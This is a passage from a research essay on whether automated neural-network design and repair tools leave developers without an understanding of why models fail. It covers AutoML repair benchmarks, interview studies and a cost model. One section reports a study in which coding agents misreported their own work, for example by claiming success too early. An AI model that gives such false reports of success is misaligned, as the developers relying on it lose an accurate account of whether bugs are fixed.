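The other 21 began as working networks, and a program then made one harmful change to each, such as a different learning rate or loss function. The cause of each of these failures is certain, because the network worked until the change. The causes of the real faults are less certain. For example, the known fix for one of them changes five things at once, and the benchmark doesn't establish which of these mattered.

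Three of the four repair tools are general searches over hyperparameters. Random search tries settings at random. HEBO and BOHB use Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick settings that look promising or whose results are hard to predict. All three could change nine kinds of decision that often cause problems in practice, including the loss function, the learning rate, the number of layers and the activation functions (nonlinear functions that a network applies to its neurons' outputs).

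The remaining tool, AutoTrainer, monitors training for symptoms of five known problems, such as a loss that oscillates or gradients (the quantities that determine how each weight changes) that shrink towards zero. When it detects one, it tries a built-in list of remedies in order until the symptom disappears.

Kim and colleagues gave each tool 10, 20 or 50 times as long as the faulty network had taken to train, and ran it ten times. They used one part of the test data to guide the search and held out another to judge the result, so the final test was of the same kind as the one that guided the search.

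### What the searches repaired

A repair counted as successful if it was significantly better than the faulty network, even if it fell well short of the known fix. All four tools could run in 52 cases, counting each time budget separately. HEBO succeeded in 36 of them, BOHB in 35, random search in 33 and AutoTrainer in 27.

To measure how far each repair went, Kim and colleagues compared its gain with that of the known fix:

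$$IR = \frac{M_{patch} - M_{fault}}{M_{fix} - M_{fault}}$$

Here $M$ is the network's accuracy, measured with the searched repair, with the fault, and with the known fix. For one Stack Overflow fault, accuracy was 45% before repair and 100% with the known fix. Random search raised it to 60% on average, a gain of 15 out of a possible 55 points, so its improvement rate was 0.27. At the middle budget, the median rate was 0.55 for both random search and HEBO, 0.45 for BOHB and 0.18 for AutoTrainer. A typical successful search closed about half the gap between the faulty network's accuracy and that of the known fix. Longer searches did better, except with AutoTrainer, which soon ran out of repairs to try.

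Random search performed this well without using the faulty network. It designs another network for the same task, whereas HEBO and BOHB start from the faulty network's settings. Most of the successful repairs therefore needed no information about what had gone wrong.

The table shows average accuracy for five of the faults at the middle budget. In Kim and colleagues' labels, D marks a real fault, R marks an injected fault in a network that sorts news stories, and C marks an injected fault in a network that classifies CIFAR-10 images.

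| Fault | What was wrong | Faulty network | Random search | HEBO | AutoTrainer | Known fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | Activation function, loss function, learning rate | 10% | 95% | 94% | 10% | 94% |
| D8 | Optimizer, learning rate | 22% | 57% | 57% | 54% | 33% |
| D9 | Data preprocessing, activation function, batch size | 10% | 13% | 13% | 10% | 99% |
| R4 | Loss function | 66% | 70% | 67% | 81% | 82% |
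| C2 | Number of epochs | 52% | 52% | 52% | Not applicable | 70% |

The searches beat the developers' own fix for D8 by a wide margin. They did not improve C2, although its fault was a single wrong number they could change. The CIFAR-10 network has 27 settings, about twice as many as the news network, and Kim and colleagues think the search space was too large for the time allowed. They also warn that most of the real faults in such collections are toy examples with tiny or even random training data. Success on the real faults is therefore weak evidence about large models.

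### One fault from symptom to repair

D4 is the clearest success. The faulty network had an accuracy of 10%. The developers raised it to 94% by replacing the activation function, the loss function and the learning rate. Random search reached 95%.

A developer who wanted to learn from that repair would compare the old settings with the new ones, but almost all of them would be different. The repairs from random search, HEBO and BOHB typically changed 80–90% of a network's settings, which for D4 means 10 or 11 out of 12. The three faulty settings are probably among those changed, along with seven or eight others.

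Kim and colleagues also measured what share of the kinds of change in the known fix appeared in the repair found by search. The average for the real faults was 97%. This doesn't show that the searches nearly always found the fault, because a repair that changed everything would score 100%. AutoTrainer, which makes few changes, scored 26%.

Ablation could show which changes mattered. For D4, a developer would undo each of the eleven changes in turn and retrain the network. Training is partly random, so a small drop in accuracy might be luck, and it would be sensible to run each test ten times. That comes to 110 training runs, while the search that produced the repair had time for about 20. A developer whose network now works has little reason to do five times as much training to find out why, which is the temptation that premise 3 of the argument describes.

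The ablation might not give a single answer either. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, looked for other ways to repair the same networks. For up to 48 hours, they changed each faulty network one setting at a time, trained every variant ten times and made further changes to the best variants. For D4 they found 13 alternatives that did slightly better than the developers' fix and differed from it in an average of 9.5 of the 12 settings. For the injected faults they analysed, each of which had exactly one cause, they found an average of 69 alternatives.

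A failure with one definite cause can evidently have dozens of fixes, so developers learn very little about the cause when a search finds one that works.

### Repairs that left the fault in place

Two of the networks recovered even though the faults injected into them were outside what the tools could change.

One is R4 in the table, the news network with the wrong loss function. AutoTrainer has no remedy that changes the loss function, but it still raised accuracy from 66% to 81%, one point below the original network. AutoTrainer keeps training the existing network instead of starting again, so the extra training may explain part of the gain.

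The other network estimates where a person is looking from an image of their eye. The injected fault was an unneeded penalty on large weights, which none of the four tools could remove. HEBO left the penalty in place but reduced the network's error from 0.118 to 0.004, which is lower than the 0.044 it had before the fault was injected.

These are symptom fixes in the strict sense, but it is less clear that they did any harm. The networks only had to score well, and they did so on data that the search had not used. The eye images came from a simulator, so photographs of real eyes would have tested the repair more rigorously. Without such a test, the two cases show that search can leave the cause of a failure untouched, but they don't show the failure coming back.

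The tools failed to repair D9. Its known fix included a change to preprocessing, which converts raw data into the form that the network receives, and none of the tools could change that. They could change the other two parts of the fix, the activation function and the batch size (how many examples the network processes between weight updates), but accuracy reached only 13%, against 99% with the full fix. The likely explanation is that preprocessing caused most of the damage, and no amount of searching over the remaining settings would have revealed it. The corner marks in the hospital example are a fault of the same type.

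### Patches that only pass the tests

Researchers who repair ordinary software automatically ran into this problem earlier. A tool called GenProg mutates and recombines a program's code until the program passes its tests, and in 2012 its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs. Zichao Qi, Fan Long and Martin Rinard re-examined the patches in 2015. Many did not even pass the tests, because of errors in how the original experiments had checked them. Most of the patches that did pass were still wrong, and they counted correct fixes for only two of the 105 bugs. Most of the patches amounted to deleting some of the program's functions. If a test only checks that a program doesn't crash when it saves a file, a patch that removes the saving will pass.

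The comparison between repairing software and repairing networks is useful up to a point. A software test suite may check a function with only a handful of inputs, so a patch can pass by handling those inputs and no others. A network's test set usually contains thousands of examples, and a network that had lost a useful ability would score worse on it. "Correct" also has a clearer meaning for a program, because a programmer can read the patch and judge whether the code now does what it should. A learning rate can only be judged by how well it works with the rest of the training setup.

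Kim and colleagues point out that software repair tools include a step that removes unnecessary changes from a patch, so that a developer can see what fixed the bug. They found no equivalent for repairs to a network's design, and expected the randomness of training to make one difficult to build.

### A search that reads symptoms

The general searches above looked only at the final score, not at how training had gone. In *DREAM*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2024) thought this was one reason AutoML tools so often stall, and they built a search that uses more of the evidence from training.

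The researchers began by debugging two popular AutoML tools by hand: AutoKeras, which is open source, and Microsoft's NNI. They set a target of 75% accuracy on CIFAR-100. One of AutoKeras's three search strategies took 9.5 hours to reach it, and the other two never did, nor did either of NNI's two strategies. In another experiment, they ran an AutoKeras strategy ten times with 30 trials per run. On average, only about three of the 30 trials improved on the best model so far.

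Zhang and colleagues traced the stalls to three shortcomings. The search space lacked many useful settings. For example, AutoKeras used the same activation function and method of setting initial weights in every search. The strategies for choosing the next trial were close to guesswork, because they had too few results to learn from. The evaluator returned a single number, which did not show how training had gone wrong.

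They tested the first of these directly by taking 200 models that AutoKeras had produced and changing only their training settings, such as the optimizer or the learning rate schedule. Accuracy rose by more than 10% in 54 of the models.

DREAM, the tool they built, adds 36 possible changes to the search space and then repeats a loop:

1. It trains the current model and records its loss, accuracy, gradients and weights.
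2. It reduces these records to a condition with four parts: the type of architecture, whether training is converging slowly, whether the gradients are abnormal, and whether any weights have overflowed. Each part has a fixed rule. Convergence counts as slow, for instance, if accuracy changes by less than 0.01 from one epoch to the next.
3. It looks up that condition in a table and applies the highest-ranked change that the model doesn't already have.
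4. It trains the changed model, keeps whichever model is best so far and starts again.

The table comes from an earlier experiment. Zhang and colleagues trained 300 random models on three other datasets, sorted them by condition, and tried every possible change on each one. The priority of setting option $o$ to value $v$ under condition $c$ is the average gain in accuracy over the $n$ models in that condition:

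$$\text{priority}(o{=}v \mid c) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\text{acc}_i^{\,o=v} - \text{acc}_i\right)$$

In DREAM's worked example, a model starts at 52% accuracy. It has no special architecture, and its convergence, gradients and weights are all normal. For that condition the table recommends Xception, an image network designed by hand, and switching to it raises accuracy to 78%. The top recommendation for an Xception model is to start from weights trained on another dataset. This model already does, so DREAM applies the next recommendation, which is to let those weights change during training, and accuracy rises to 82%.

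Over 20 searches on four image datasets, DREAM's best models averaged 83.0%, compared with 65.7% for the best AutoKeras strategy. All 20 DREAM searches reached the 70% target, compared with 20 of the 60 AutoKeras searches. On two sets of short texts, DREAM's advantage was small, at 81.1% against 79.4%. The searches used these same validation scores to choose their models, so the absolute figures are probably a little too high for every method.

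DREAM's loop was also faster. In one search on CIFAR-100, it reached 70% accuracy in 0.61 hours. The best AutoKeras strategy took 5.45 hours, and another had not reached 70% after 43 hours. This comparison used AutoKeras's original search space, so the extra settings did not contribute to the speedup.

### Whether a symptom is a cause

Zhang and colleagues describe slow convergence as a typical root cause of poor models. By the definition used here it is a symptom, since something else makes the convergence slow. DREAM doesn't identify the underlying cause. It applies the change that helped most, on average, when earlier models were in a similar condition. Similarly, a doctor could help many patients without diagnosing them by using a table of complaints and the pills that most often relieved them.

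It isn't clear how much the symptoms contribute. In the worked example all of them were normal, so the architecture alone determined what to do next. Similarly, in the table rows that Zhang and colleagues print, the first recommendation for models built on EfficientNet, another hand-designed network, is the same in all four conditions listed, whether convergence is slow or normal and whichever gradient problem the model has. Much of DREAM's success may come from the fact that Xception with pretrained weights is a good image classifier.

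They compared their table with three random orderings of the changes, which performed badly. On Tiny-ImageNet, the best random ordering reached 56.5% and DREAM reached 83.6%. This shows that a good ordering helps, but not that reading symptoms does. To show that, DREAM would have had to beat a single good ordering applied to every model regardless of its symptoms.

In an earlier version of *DREAM*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) included a step that detected stalled searches and left the others alone. It counted a search as stalled if it had missed its target after a set time or had not improved for a set number of trials. But they set both thresholds to zero in the main experiments, so DREAM treated every search as stalled.

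DREAM makes a much stronger case for having found a cause. One experiment tested the suspicion that the search space was too narrow by widening it while keeping AutoKeras's own search strategies. Over six searches, the average best accuracy rose from 48.9% to 81.3%. This gain was almost as large as with the full DREAM system, although these searches took much longer to reach 70%. Every winning model used a newly added option, training a pretrained network in two or three steps, which offers an explanation for the gain. DREAM's gains also carried over to datasets that were not used to build the table.

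A few researchers made the diagnosis once, by examining AutoKeras, a tool that thousands of others use. Everyone who runs DREAM benefits from their findings without having to learn them. Whether this counts as a loss of understanding depends on whose understanding matters. AutoKeras's users didn't know why their searches stalled before DREAM either.

### Inferring which settings cause a crash

Maro, the tool presented in *Automatically Debugging AutoML Pipelines using Maro* (Dolby, Tsay and Hirzel, 2022), comes closer to diagnosis, but on an easier kind of failure. It deals with runs that crash. AutoML tools try many combinations of data-processing steps and settings, and some combinations don't work. The AutoML tools usually skip these, so the developer never learns what was wrong.

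In the paper's main example, a data scientist sets up three steps: fill in missing values, turn categories into numbers, and train a classifier. The AutoML tool tries 20 versions, and 15 crash. Maro gives the settings of all 20 to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions, and uses it to find a rule that separates the crashes from the successes. It then prints advice in plain English to fill in missing values with the most frequent value. Dolby and colleagues explain that this works because the data consists of categories, and some of the other methods, such as taking the median, need numbers. With this restriction, all 20 new runs succeed.

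Dolby and colleagues tried Maro on 20 such pipelines and counted a repair as successful if 20 further runs produced no crash. Maro repaired 17, while two simpler methods repaired seven each. The repairs did not significantly change the accuracy of the best model or the time needed to find it.

Maro works from the log that every search produces, and it identifies a specific factor. But the rule it infers is a correlation, and with few runs the rule can exclude more values than necessary. In one case the ideal repair was to keep a setting at 15 or below. Maro inferred a limit of 8 from 20 runs and a limit of 13 from 50 runs. The new runs partly test the rule by intervention, but they can only show that the restricted space is safe, not that everything outside it crashes. A person still has to work out how the crash happens, though Maro gives them one short rule to consider instead of eleven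 changed settings.

Crashes also make this much easier than it would be for D4 or R4. A run either crashes or it doesn't, so one bad setting can produce a pattern with no exceptions, whereas poor accuracy comes in degrees and varies between training runs.

### When a language model names the fault

The 2025 study by Kim and colleagues also tested programs that diagnose faulty networks without repairing them. The best of four specialised tools found 31% of the known faults on average, or 61% when any of the alternative repairs could count as the right answer. GPT-4, which received only the code and a short description of the task, found 84% and 91% on the same two measures. On D4 it named all three faults, while the best of the specialised tools named two.

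Despite these figures, many of GPT-4's six or seven suggestions per network were wrong or too general to act on, so a developer would still need experiments to find the right ones. GPT-4 did worse on the real faults than on the injected ones, and it almost never found two of the real ones. It may also have seen some of the real faults in training, since they come from public questions with public answers.

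GPT-4 was also the best at repair, ahead of the second-best tool by 82%. In a preliminary test, Kim and colleagues told GPT models which settings were faulty before asking for a repair, and the results hardly changed. The models may have already identified the faults, or they may have replaced whatever settings they were given with ones that usually work, much as DREAM does, so that a correct diagnosis made no difference. The repaired networks would look the same either way, so a developer couldn't tell from a good score which had happened.

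## How developers respond to failure, with AutoML tools and by hand

Premise 3 is that easy searching leads developers to search again instead of diagnosing the failure. The repair experiments tested programs, not developers, so the most direct evidence on this premise comes from two sets of interviews with people who used AutoML tools at work.

In *Whither AutoML?* (2021), Xin, Wu and colleagues interviewed 16 AutoML users between October 2019 and March 2020. Most were data scientists, engineers or researchers, and they averaged five years' experience of machine learning. They used AutoML for tasks such as detecting fraudulent payments and predicting how patients would respond to drugs. In *AutoML in The Wild* (2023), Sun, Song and colleagues interviewed 19 users between May and July 2022, and asked which limitations they had run into and how they coped.

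### What AutoML users did with poor results

Neither study followed a failure from discovery to repair, but the interviewees described many smaller episodes. These seven show the range.

| Study | User | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xin and colleagues | Researcher detecting brand logos | Wanted to add more training images | Had to start a whole new search |
| Xin and colleagues | Biomedical researcher | The tool chose a very complicated model | Allowed only one simple kind of linear model, which did better |
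| Sun and colleagues | Researcher testing a voice app | Speech recognition turned "7 to 9" into "729" | Asked people to say "7 to 9 AM" |
| Sun and colleagues | Software engineer in finance | Could not tell whether new credit scores were reliable | Compared them with scores from an existing model |
| Xin and colleagues | Supply-chain manager | Some classes were much rarer than others | Corrected the data by hand before the search |
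| Xin and colleagues | Data scientist in travel | The tool rarely noticed when the inputs gave away the answer | Restructured the data by hand |
| Xin and colleagues | Data scientist analysing videos | The reported 94% accuracy could not be reproduced | Opened up the model, then abandoned the tool |

The logo researcher came closest to repeated search, but had little choice, because the tool carried nothing over from one search to the next and any change meant starting again. It is unclear from the biomedical researcher's account whether she reran the tool with a narrower search space or fitted the simple model herself. Either way, she was not repeating the search blindly. She acted on a guess that the problem was too much complexity, though she had not diagnosed the failure.

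The voice app is a clear example of fixing a symptom. The researcher told Sun and colleagues that she didn't know how to improve the recognition, so she changed what people said to the app. That was probably good enough for a user study.

The people who corrected their data knew that when inputs give away the answer, a model can score very well in testing and fail in use, much like the X-ray network with its corner marks. According to the data scientist in travel, the tool caught this problem only when an input matched the answer almost perfectly.

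The video analyst did leave the tool to investigate, but learned little. After a couple of hours examining the model, the team found that its structure came from a paper the tool's makers had written. This didn't explain why the model no longer reached 94%. The search may have overfitted the data it used for scoring, a risk that *iNNspector* (2024) gives as a reason to debug AutoML models systematically. But nobody tested that explanation, and the analyst went back to building models by hand.

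Many of the interviewees replaced the searched model with one they had made themselves, a response missing from premise 3, which includes only searching again and diagnosing. Six of the 16 people in Xin and colleagues' study said they worked by hand on critical projects because they had to justify the architecture and hyperparameters. One of the six, the logo researcher, had used a tool that was completely open to inspection, but could look at any architecture it had tried and still have "no idea what it's doing". A good score on one run was not enough to put the model into production.

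Five of the people Sun and colleagues interviewed were similarly cautious about using AutoML where mistakes have serious consequences, and those in healthcare tended to avoid it. One said that the tools "cannot take responsibility". Others checked the learning curves or compared the results of several searches before they trusted a model. These checks can show that a model has a problem without identifying the cause.

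One machine learning researcher described to Sun and colleagues the arrangement that comes closest to what premise 3 predicts. New data goes through the whole AutoML process in the background, and if the result passes a threshold, the researcher can deploy the new model automatically. A failure would hold up deployment only if it lowered the score. But the researcher also sampled several searches and measured how their results differed, so even here the researcher did more than repeat the process.

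### Users who cannot diagnose

The interviewees were mostly experienced, and had agreed to spend up to an hour talking about AutoML. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that such volunteers may be more active than typical users. They also found that people with less expertise, the group AutoML's makers promote it to, relied more on a tool's built-in features and were less likely to work around its limits.

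Arzani, Hsieh and Chen (2021), in *Interpret-able feedback for AutoML systems*, give the example of a networking expert who uses AutoML to predict when an application should use Scream, a method of controlling how fast data travels over a network. The model fails to recognise cases in which another method would be better. A machine learning specialist would see that the training data was unbalanced between the two answers, but the networking expert cannot find this out without hiring a specialist or becoming one.

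Arzani and colleagues wrote a program that gives such users hints about what data to collect. Many AutoML tools return a group of models that vote, and the program plots how each model's prediction changes as one input changes, then marks the ranges where the predictions differ most. In the Scream example, they differed most for very slow and very fast connections, so the expert should collect more data there. This kind of feedback raised accuracy by 7–8%.

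One version of the program runs the entire AutoML search ten times and compares the results. Where equally good runs disagree, the data does not determine the answer, so repeating a search can be part of a diagnosis. The expert still has to examine the disagreements, and a developer who keeps only the best score discards that information.

Some developers don't fix the failures they find. In *Trustworthy AI in practice* (2024), a survey of AI practitioners, 34 people reported what happened after they found a problem with a system's trustworthiness. In 12 cases their own team dealt with it, in five a third party did, and in 17 nobody fixed it. The survey covered AI practitioners generally, so these figures can't be attributed to automated design, but they do suggest that practitioners in general don't always diagnose failures.

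### Developers who work with coding agents

Newer evidence comes from people who write software with AI agents. A developer who rejects one attempt and asks for another is running a kind of search, in which the agent produces candidates and the developer or a set of tests scores them. This resembles AutoML, although a coding agent is not an AutoML tool.

Some people do this without trying to understand the failure. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites a study by Chou and colleagues of livestreamed "vibe coding", in which people concentrate on prompting and pay little attention to the code. Some participants kept repeating the same prompt, which Chou and colleagues called dice rolling. One pasted in 31 error messages in a row. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of practitioners' accounts from outside the academic literature, lists "reprompting instead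 of debugging" among its themes.

Professionals seem to behave differently, at least under observation. In the same study that cites the livestreams, nine of the 13 experienced developers observed at work carefully reviewed every change. But careful developers also need many attempts. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers sent an agent 269 prompts while working on 33 issues, about eight per issue, and were satisfied with the final result on 16 of them.

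Larger studies use logs instead of observation. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them. The developers asked agents for explanations as well as output. Requests to understand existing code made up 18% of prompts, while requests to debug and requests for new code each made up 12%. In sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, users interrupted or objected to about half of the agent's turns.

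Baumann and colleagues sorted objections into corrections, rejections and reports of failure, but did not separate demands to try again from precise accounts of the bug. Even a pasted error message does not show that the developer understood the failure, because the agent may read the message and find the cause without the developer learning anything.

They also found that users objected about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when users shared the work with it. But a security scanner found 0.47 new flaws per thousand lines in the agent-written commits, compared with 0.15 in the shared ones. The projects may have differed in other ways, but the figures are consistent with the idea that people respond to the failures they can see, since a security flaw usually has no visible effect until someone exploits it.

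Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. The episodes came from 20,574 sessions, some of which were from an earlier release of the SWE-chat data. In about 12% of episodes the agent had misread the project or misdiagnosed a technical problem, and in 23% it had misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early. Only 9% of the episodes were visibly resolved, and in 91% of those the user had to correct the agent explicitly.

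Developers did not necessarily give up on the cases outside the 9%, because the log did not record fixes they quietly made in an editor. A language model also did the labelling, and it agreed with human experts about 82% of the time. The false reports of success matter more here, because a developer who relies on the agent to say whether a bug is gone has delegated the evaluation as well as the search.

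### What this leaves open about frontier laboratories

People who worry about this argument are mostly thinking of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Neither interview study identifies anyone from one of these companies, although three of Sun and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies with more than 50,000 employees. Both sets of interviews took place before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and many of the models involved were small enough to retrain casually.

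It isn't obvious whether frontier laboratories investigate failures more or less than other developers do. They can't casually repeat a training run that takes months, and they may employ researchers whose whole job is to explain model behaviour. But they can search over training recipes on small models or repeat the shorter stages that follow the main run. They also have rivals, and an open-ended investigation could delay a release.

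Interviews would not settle this, even if the laboratories agreed to them, because people describe only what they remember and are willing to admit. A developer who patched a symptom may also believe that they fixed the cause. A laboratory's incident records would be a better source, showing what the team tried first, whether an experiment identified the cause, and whether the failure came back.

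### When searching again is the better choice

Repeated search sounds like negligence, but it can be a sensible decision. Suppose that each search costs $c$ and clears the observed failure with probability $p$. If the attempts are independent, a developer needs $1/p$ of them on average and spends $c/p$. A diagnosis, including the repair that follows from it, costs $d$. The failure comes back with probability $r_1$ after a search and $r_2$ after a diagnosis, and causes a loss $L$ if it does. The expected costs are

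$$\text{search: } \frac{c}{p} + r_1 L \qquad\qquad \text{diagnosis: } d + r_2 L$$

If $r_1$ is greater than $r_2$, diagnosis is cheaper whenever

$$L > \frac{d - c/p}{r_1 - r_2}$$

Suppose a search costs $10,000 and works half the time, so clearing the failure costs $20,000 on average, while a diagnosis costs $60,000. The failure returns 40% of the time after a search and 10% of the time after a diagnosis. The diagnosis costs $40,000 more and lowers the risk of recurrence by 30 percentage points, so it is worth the extra money if a recurrence would cost more than about $133,000.

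If the price of a search falls to $1,000, the threshold rises to about $193,000, and a developer facing a loss of $150,000 should switch from diagnosing to searching, even though the failure is the same. This is premise 3 in terms of costs, and it doesn't assume that developers are lazy.

The effect has a limit, however. Even if searches were free, the threshold would be only $200,000, because the cost of diagnosis and the chances of recurrence matter more by then. Changing those has a larger effect:

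| Illustrative case | Diagnosis pays if a recurrence costs more than |
|---|---|
| Search costs $10,000 | $133,000 |
| Search costs $1,000 | $193,000 |
| Search costs $1,000, and a diagnosis finds the cause only half the time | $393,000 |
| Search costs $1,000, and a wider test cuts recurrence after a search to 15% | $1,160,000 |
| Search costs $1,000, and automation cuts the cost of diagnosis to $20,000 | $60,000 |

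The third case assumes that a developer who fails to find the cause goes back to searching, which amounts to replacing $d$ with $d$ divided by the chance of finding the cause. The fourth is the hospital that tests on X-rays from twenty sites. Repeated search seldom leaves the cause in place there, so developers have little reason to look for an explanation. The last case shows the effect that low-effort automated diagnosis could have, which is much larger than the effect of low-effort search.

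In this model, searching makes no sense if $c/p$ is more than $d$, because diagnosis then takes fewer resources even if the failure never recurs. This can happen when each search takes a lot of compute, as with a very large training run, or when $p$ is close to zero, as it was for the repair tools that couldn't change a network's preprocessing. Developers usually don't know $p$ in advance, but a string of failed searches is evidence that it is low.

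The formula omits two points that favour diagnosis. First, an explanation of one model's failure can help with other models. If it would prevent similar failures in five products, the developer should count the losses from all five. Second, a team can do both, searching today to get its product working again and looking for the cause next week. However, once the product is working, the team may not make time to look for the cause.

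The formula also assumes that the developer bears the whole loss. If patients or customers bear half of it and each search costs $1,000, searching stays cheaper for the developer until the total loss reaches about $387,000. Between $193,000 and $387,000, the developer saves money by leaving the cause unknown, but the total cost to everyone is higher, which is the usual argument for a legal duty.

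### Duties to explain

Under Annex XI of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models (those that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as large language models) must now document "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". They must also document what the model is designed to optimise for.

That wording is aimed at what a search leaves out, but the annex doesn't specify how good a rationale has to be. A provider who chose a learning rate by automated search could truthfully write that it scored best among 300 candidates. That is a reason for the choice, but it doesn't explain why the choice works. The regulator would have to decide whether to accept it.

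Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree to include a root cause analysis when they report a serious incident. The analysis must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The code is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models.

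This is weaker than the definition of a root cause used here because it doesn't require an intervention. A company could report that a user phrased a request unusually and that a filter missed it. Both facts might be correct and useful without explaining why training produced a model that answered the request. The duty also applies only after a serious incident, so it doesn't cover the small failures developers are supposed to learn from.

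The data scientist in travel told Xin and colleagues, with some enthusiasm, that the AutoML platform also wrote its own documentation for legal compliance. This saves work and may produce a better record than a tired engineer would, but it means that complete documentation isn't evidence that anyone understands the model.

Pressure from colleagues may matter more from day to day. A retail product manager who used AutoML to detect fraud described having to explain to business colleagues why the system had made its decision on a particular transaction. Doing this properly would have meant reading the documentation for 300 algorithms, which was too much work. "There is a lot that you let go," the manager said.

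### Does design by hand produce understanding?

The strongest objection to the argument is that people who design models by hand often can't explain them either, which casts doubt on premise 2. Two well-known designs support this objection.

Noam Shazeer's paper *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) is the best-known admission that a design worked for reasons its developer didn't explain. Shazeer had helped to invent the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. He replaced one component of each layer with versions that contain a gate, which multiplies one transformation of the data by another. He made the new layers narrower to keep the number of weights the same and the computation about the same. Several gated versions did better, and developers have since used one of them, SwiGLU, in many large language models. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement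 and attributed it to "divine benevolence".

Batch normalization is a more awkward case because it came with an explanation. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced the technique in 2015. It rescales each layer's inputs during training to keep their average and spread steady. They argued that training is slow because each layer has to keep adapting as changes in earlier layers shift its inputs, and that batch normalization reduces this shifting. The technique worked extremely well and became standard in image networks.

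Three years later, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested the explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They added random noise after the normalization, so that the inputs to each layer shifted a lot. If the explanation were right, this should have removed the benefit, but the networks trained almost as well as with ordinary batch normalization. Santurkar and colleagues argued that the technique makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change, which makes each training step more reliable. In the meantime, thousands of engineers had built networks by hand using batch normalization, and the explanation they had for it was probably wrong.

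Defenders of manual design can reply that a person who changes one thing at a time at least keeps a record from which someone can work out causes. They have a point, because causes are harder to isolate when more settings change at once. The known fix for the faulty network D4 changed three settings, while the searches typically changed ten or eleven. To find out which changes matter, including any that matter only in combination, an engineer needs to test 2³ = 8 versions of the network for three changes and 2¹¹ = 2,048 for eleven.

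The reply is weaker as a description of what people do. A developer who makes three changes at once isn't testing them one at a time, and people wrote the papers in which Yang and colleagues found so few ablations. Shazeer did make a controlled comparison, which showed clearly what helped, but he still had no idea why.

An automated search also produces a careful record, since it logs every trial. Six interviewees in Xin and colleagues' study said they had learned about architectures, algorithms or which models suit which tasks from a tool's search history. The data scientist in travel had looked at 50 models in the time a team working by hand took to review two or three, and felt that this gave a better understanding of why the model performed as it did.

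So manual and automated design differ mostly in how many things change at each step and whether anyone studies the results. But manual design still has an advantage that a log can't supply, because someone who adds a component by hand usually has an idea of what it will do. Ioffe and Szegedy's idea was specific enough for other researchers to test with an experiment, which taught the field something about training. An engineer who wants to run such a test on a searched design has to come up with the explanation first.

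## Face recognition: searching for fairer architectures

One reply to the argument is that developers can give a search safety objectives. Fairness is a good test of this because researchers can measure it, and because Shah cited fairness research to AI Impacts as evidence that developers fix problems properly. Some face recognition models are 10 to 100 times more likely to produce a false match for Black or Asian people than for white people, and false matches have put innocent Black men in jail in the United States.

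In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial programs for classifying gender from photographs worked much better for some groups than for others. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii updated their products within a year to address some of the problems, but later studies still found disparities in commercial face recognition. It isn't clear from this history whether the companies looked for the causes.

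Developers usually choose the most accurate network and then try to reduce its bias by changing the training data, adding a penalty during training or adjusting the outputs. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) found that the choice of network contributes to bias, and then searched for networks that were both accurate and fair.

### Measuring the gap

The task was face identification, in which a program receives a photograph and looks for the same person in a gallery of other photographs. The network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the program picks the gallery photograph whose numbers are closest to those of the first. If that photograph shows someone else, the match counts as an error.

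The rank of a photograph is the number of pictures of other people that are closer to it than the nearest picture of the right person. A correct match has a rank of 0, and a photograph with four wrong faces ahead of the right one has a rank of 4. The main fairness measure compares the average ranks of men and women:

$$\text{rank disparity} = \left| \text{average rank}_{\text{men}} - \text{average rank}_{\text{women}} \right|$$

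Here "men" and "women" refer to the gender labels in the datasets, which record how other people perceived the person in the photograph.

### Testing 29 architectures on the same faces

Before searching for fairer architectures, Dooley and colleagues trained 29 existing ones on two public datasets. CelebA has over 200,000 photographs of about 10,000 celebrities, and VGGFace2 has 3.1 million photographs of about 9,000 people. They used equal numbers of men and women. They trained each architecture 9 or 13 times with different loss functions, optimizers and learning rates, for 355 training runs in all.

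The networks differed widely in rank disparity, and more accurate networks weren't reliably fairer. Among networks with error below 30%, the correlation between error and disparity was only 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2. A search that scored networks only on accuracy would therefore have found a fair one mostly by luck.

This is a kind of causal knowledge, because the disparity changed when the architecture and training settings changed but the photographs stayed the same. The data was balanced, so a shortage of women in the training set can't explain the gap.

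Dooley and colleagues go further and say that biases are inherent to the architectures. That doesn't follow, because changing the architecture can reduce a bias that the old architecture didn't cause. The photographs of one group might be harder to tell apart for some reason that nobody tested, and some architectures might handle those photographs better.

They also found no significant correlation between a network's size (its number of parameters) and any of their fairness measures. *MoENAS* (2025), a method for designing networks for small devices, starts from the opposite premise, that making a network deeper and wider improves accuracy but worsens fairness disparities. Both claims may be true of the networks they cover, but a developer couldn't get a general design rule from them.

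### Searching for two things at once

A search with two objectives needs a way to compare a network that is more accurate with one that is fairer. Suppose three candidates have these results:

| Candidate | Error | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 4 points |
| B | 5% | 1 point |
| C | 6% | 3 points |

B beats C on both measures, so B dominates C, and nobody who cares only about these two measures should choose C. Neither A nor B dominates the other. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates, which here is A and B. Choosing between them requires deciding how much accuracy to give up for fairness, which the search can't determine.

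To find a front, Dooley and colleagues used an algorithm called ParEGO. It combines the error $e$ and the gap $g$ into a single cost, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that change during the search:

$$\text{cost} = \max(w_1 e,\; w_2 g) + 0.05\,(w_1 e + w_2 g)$$

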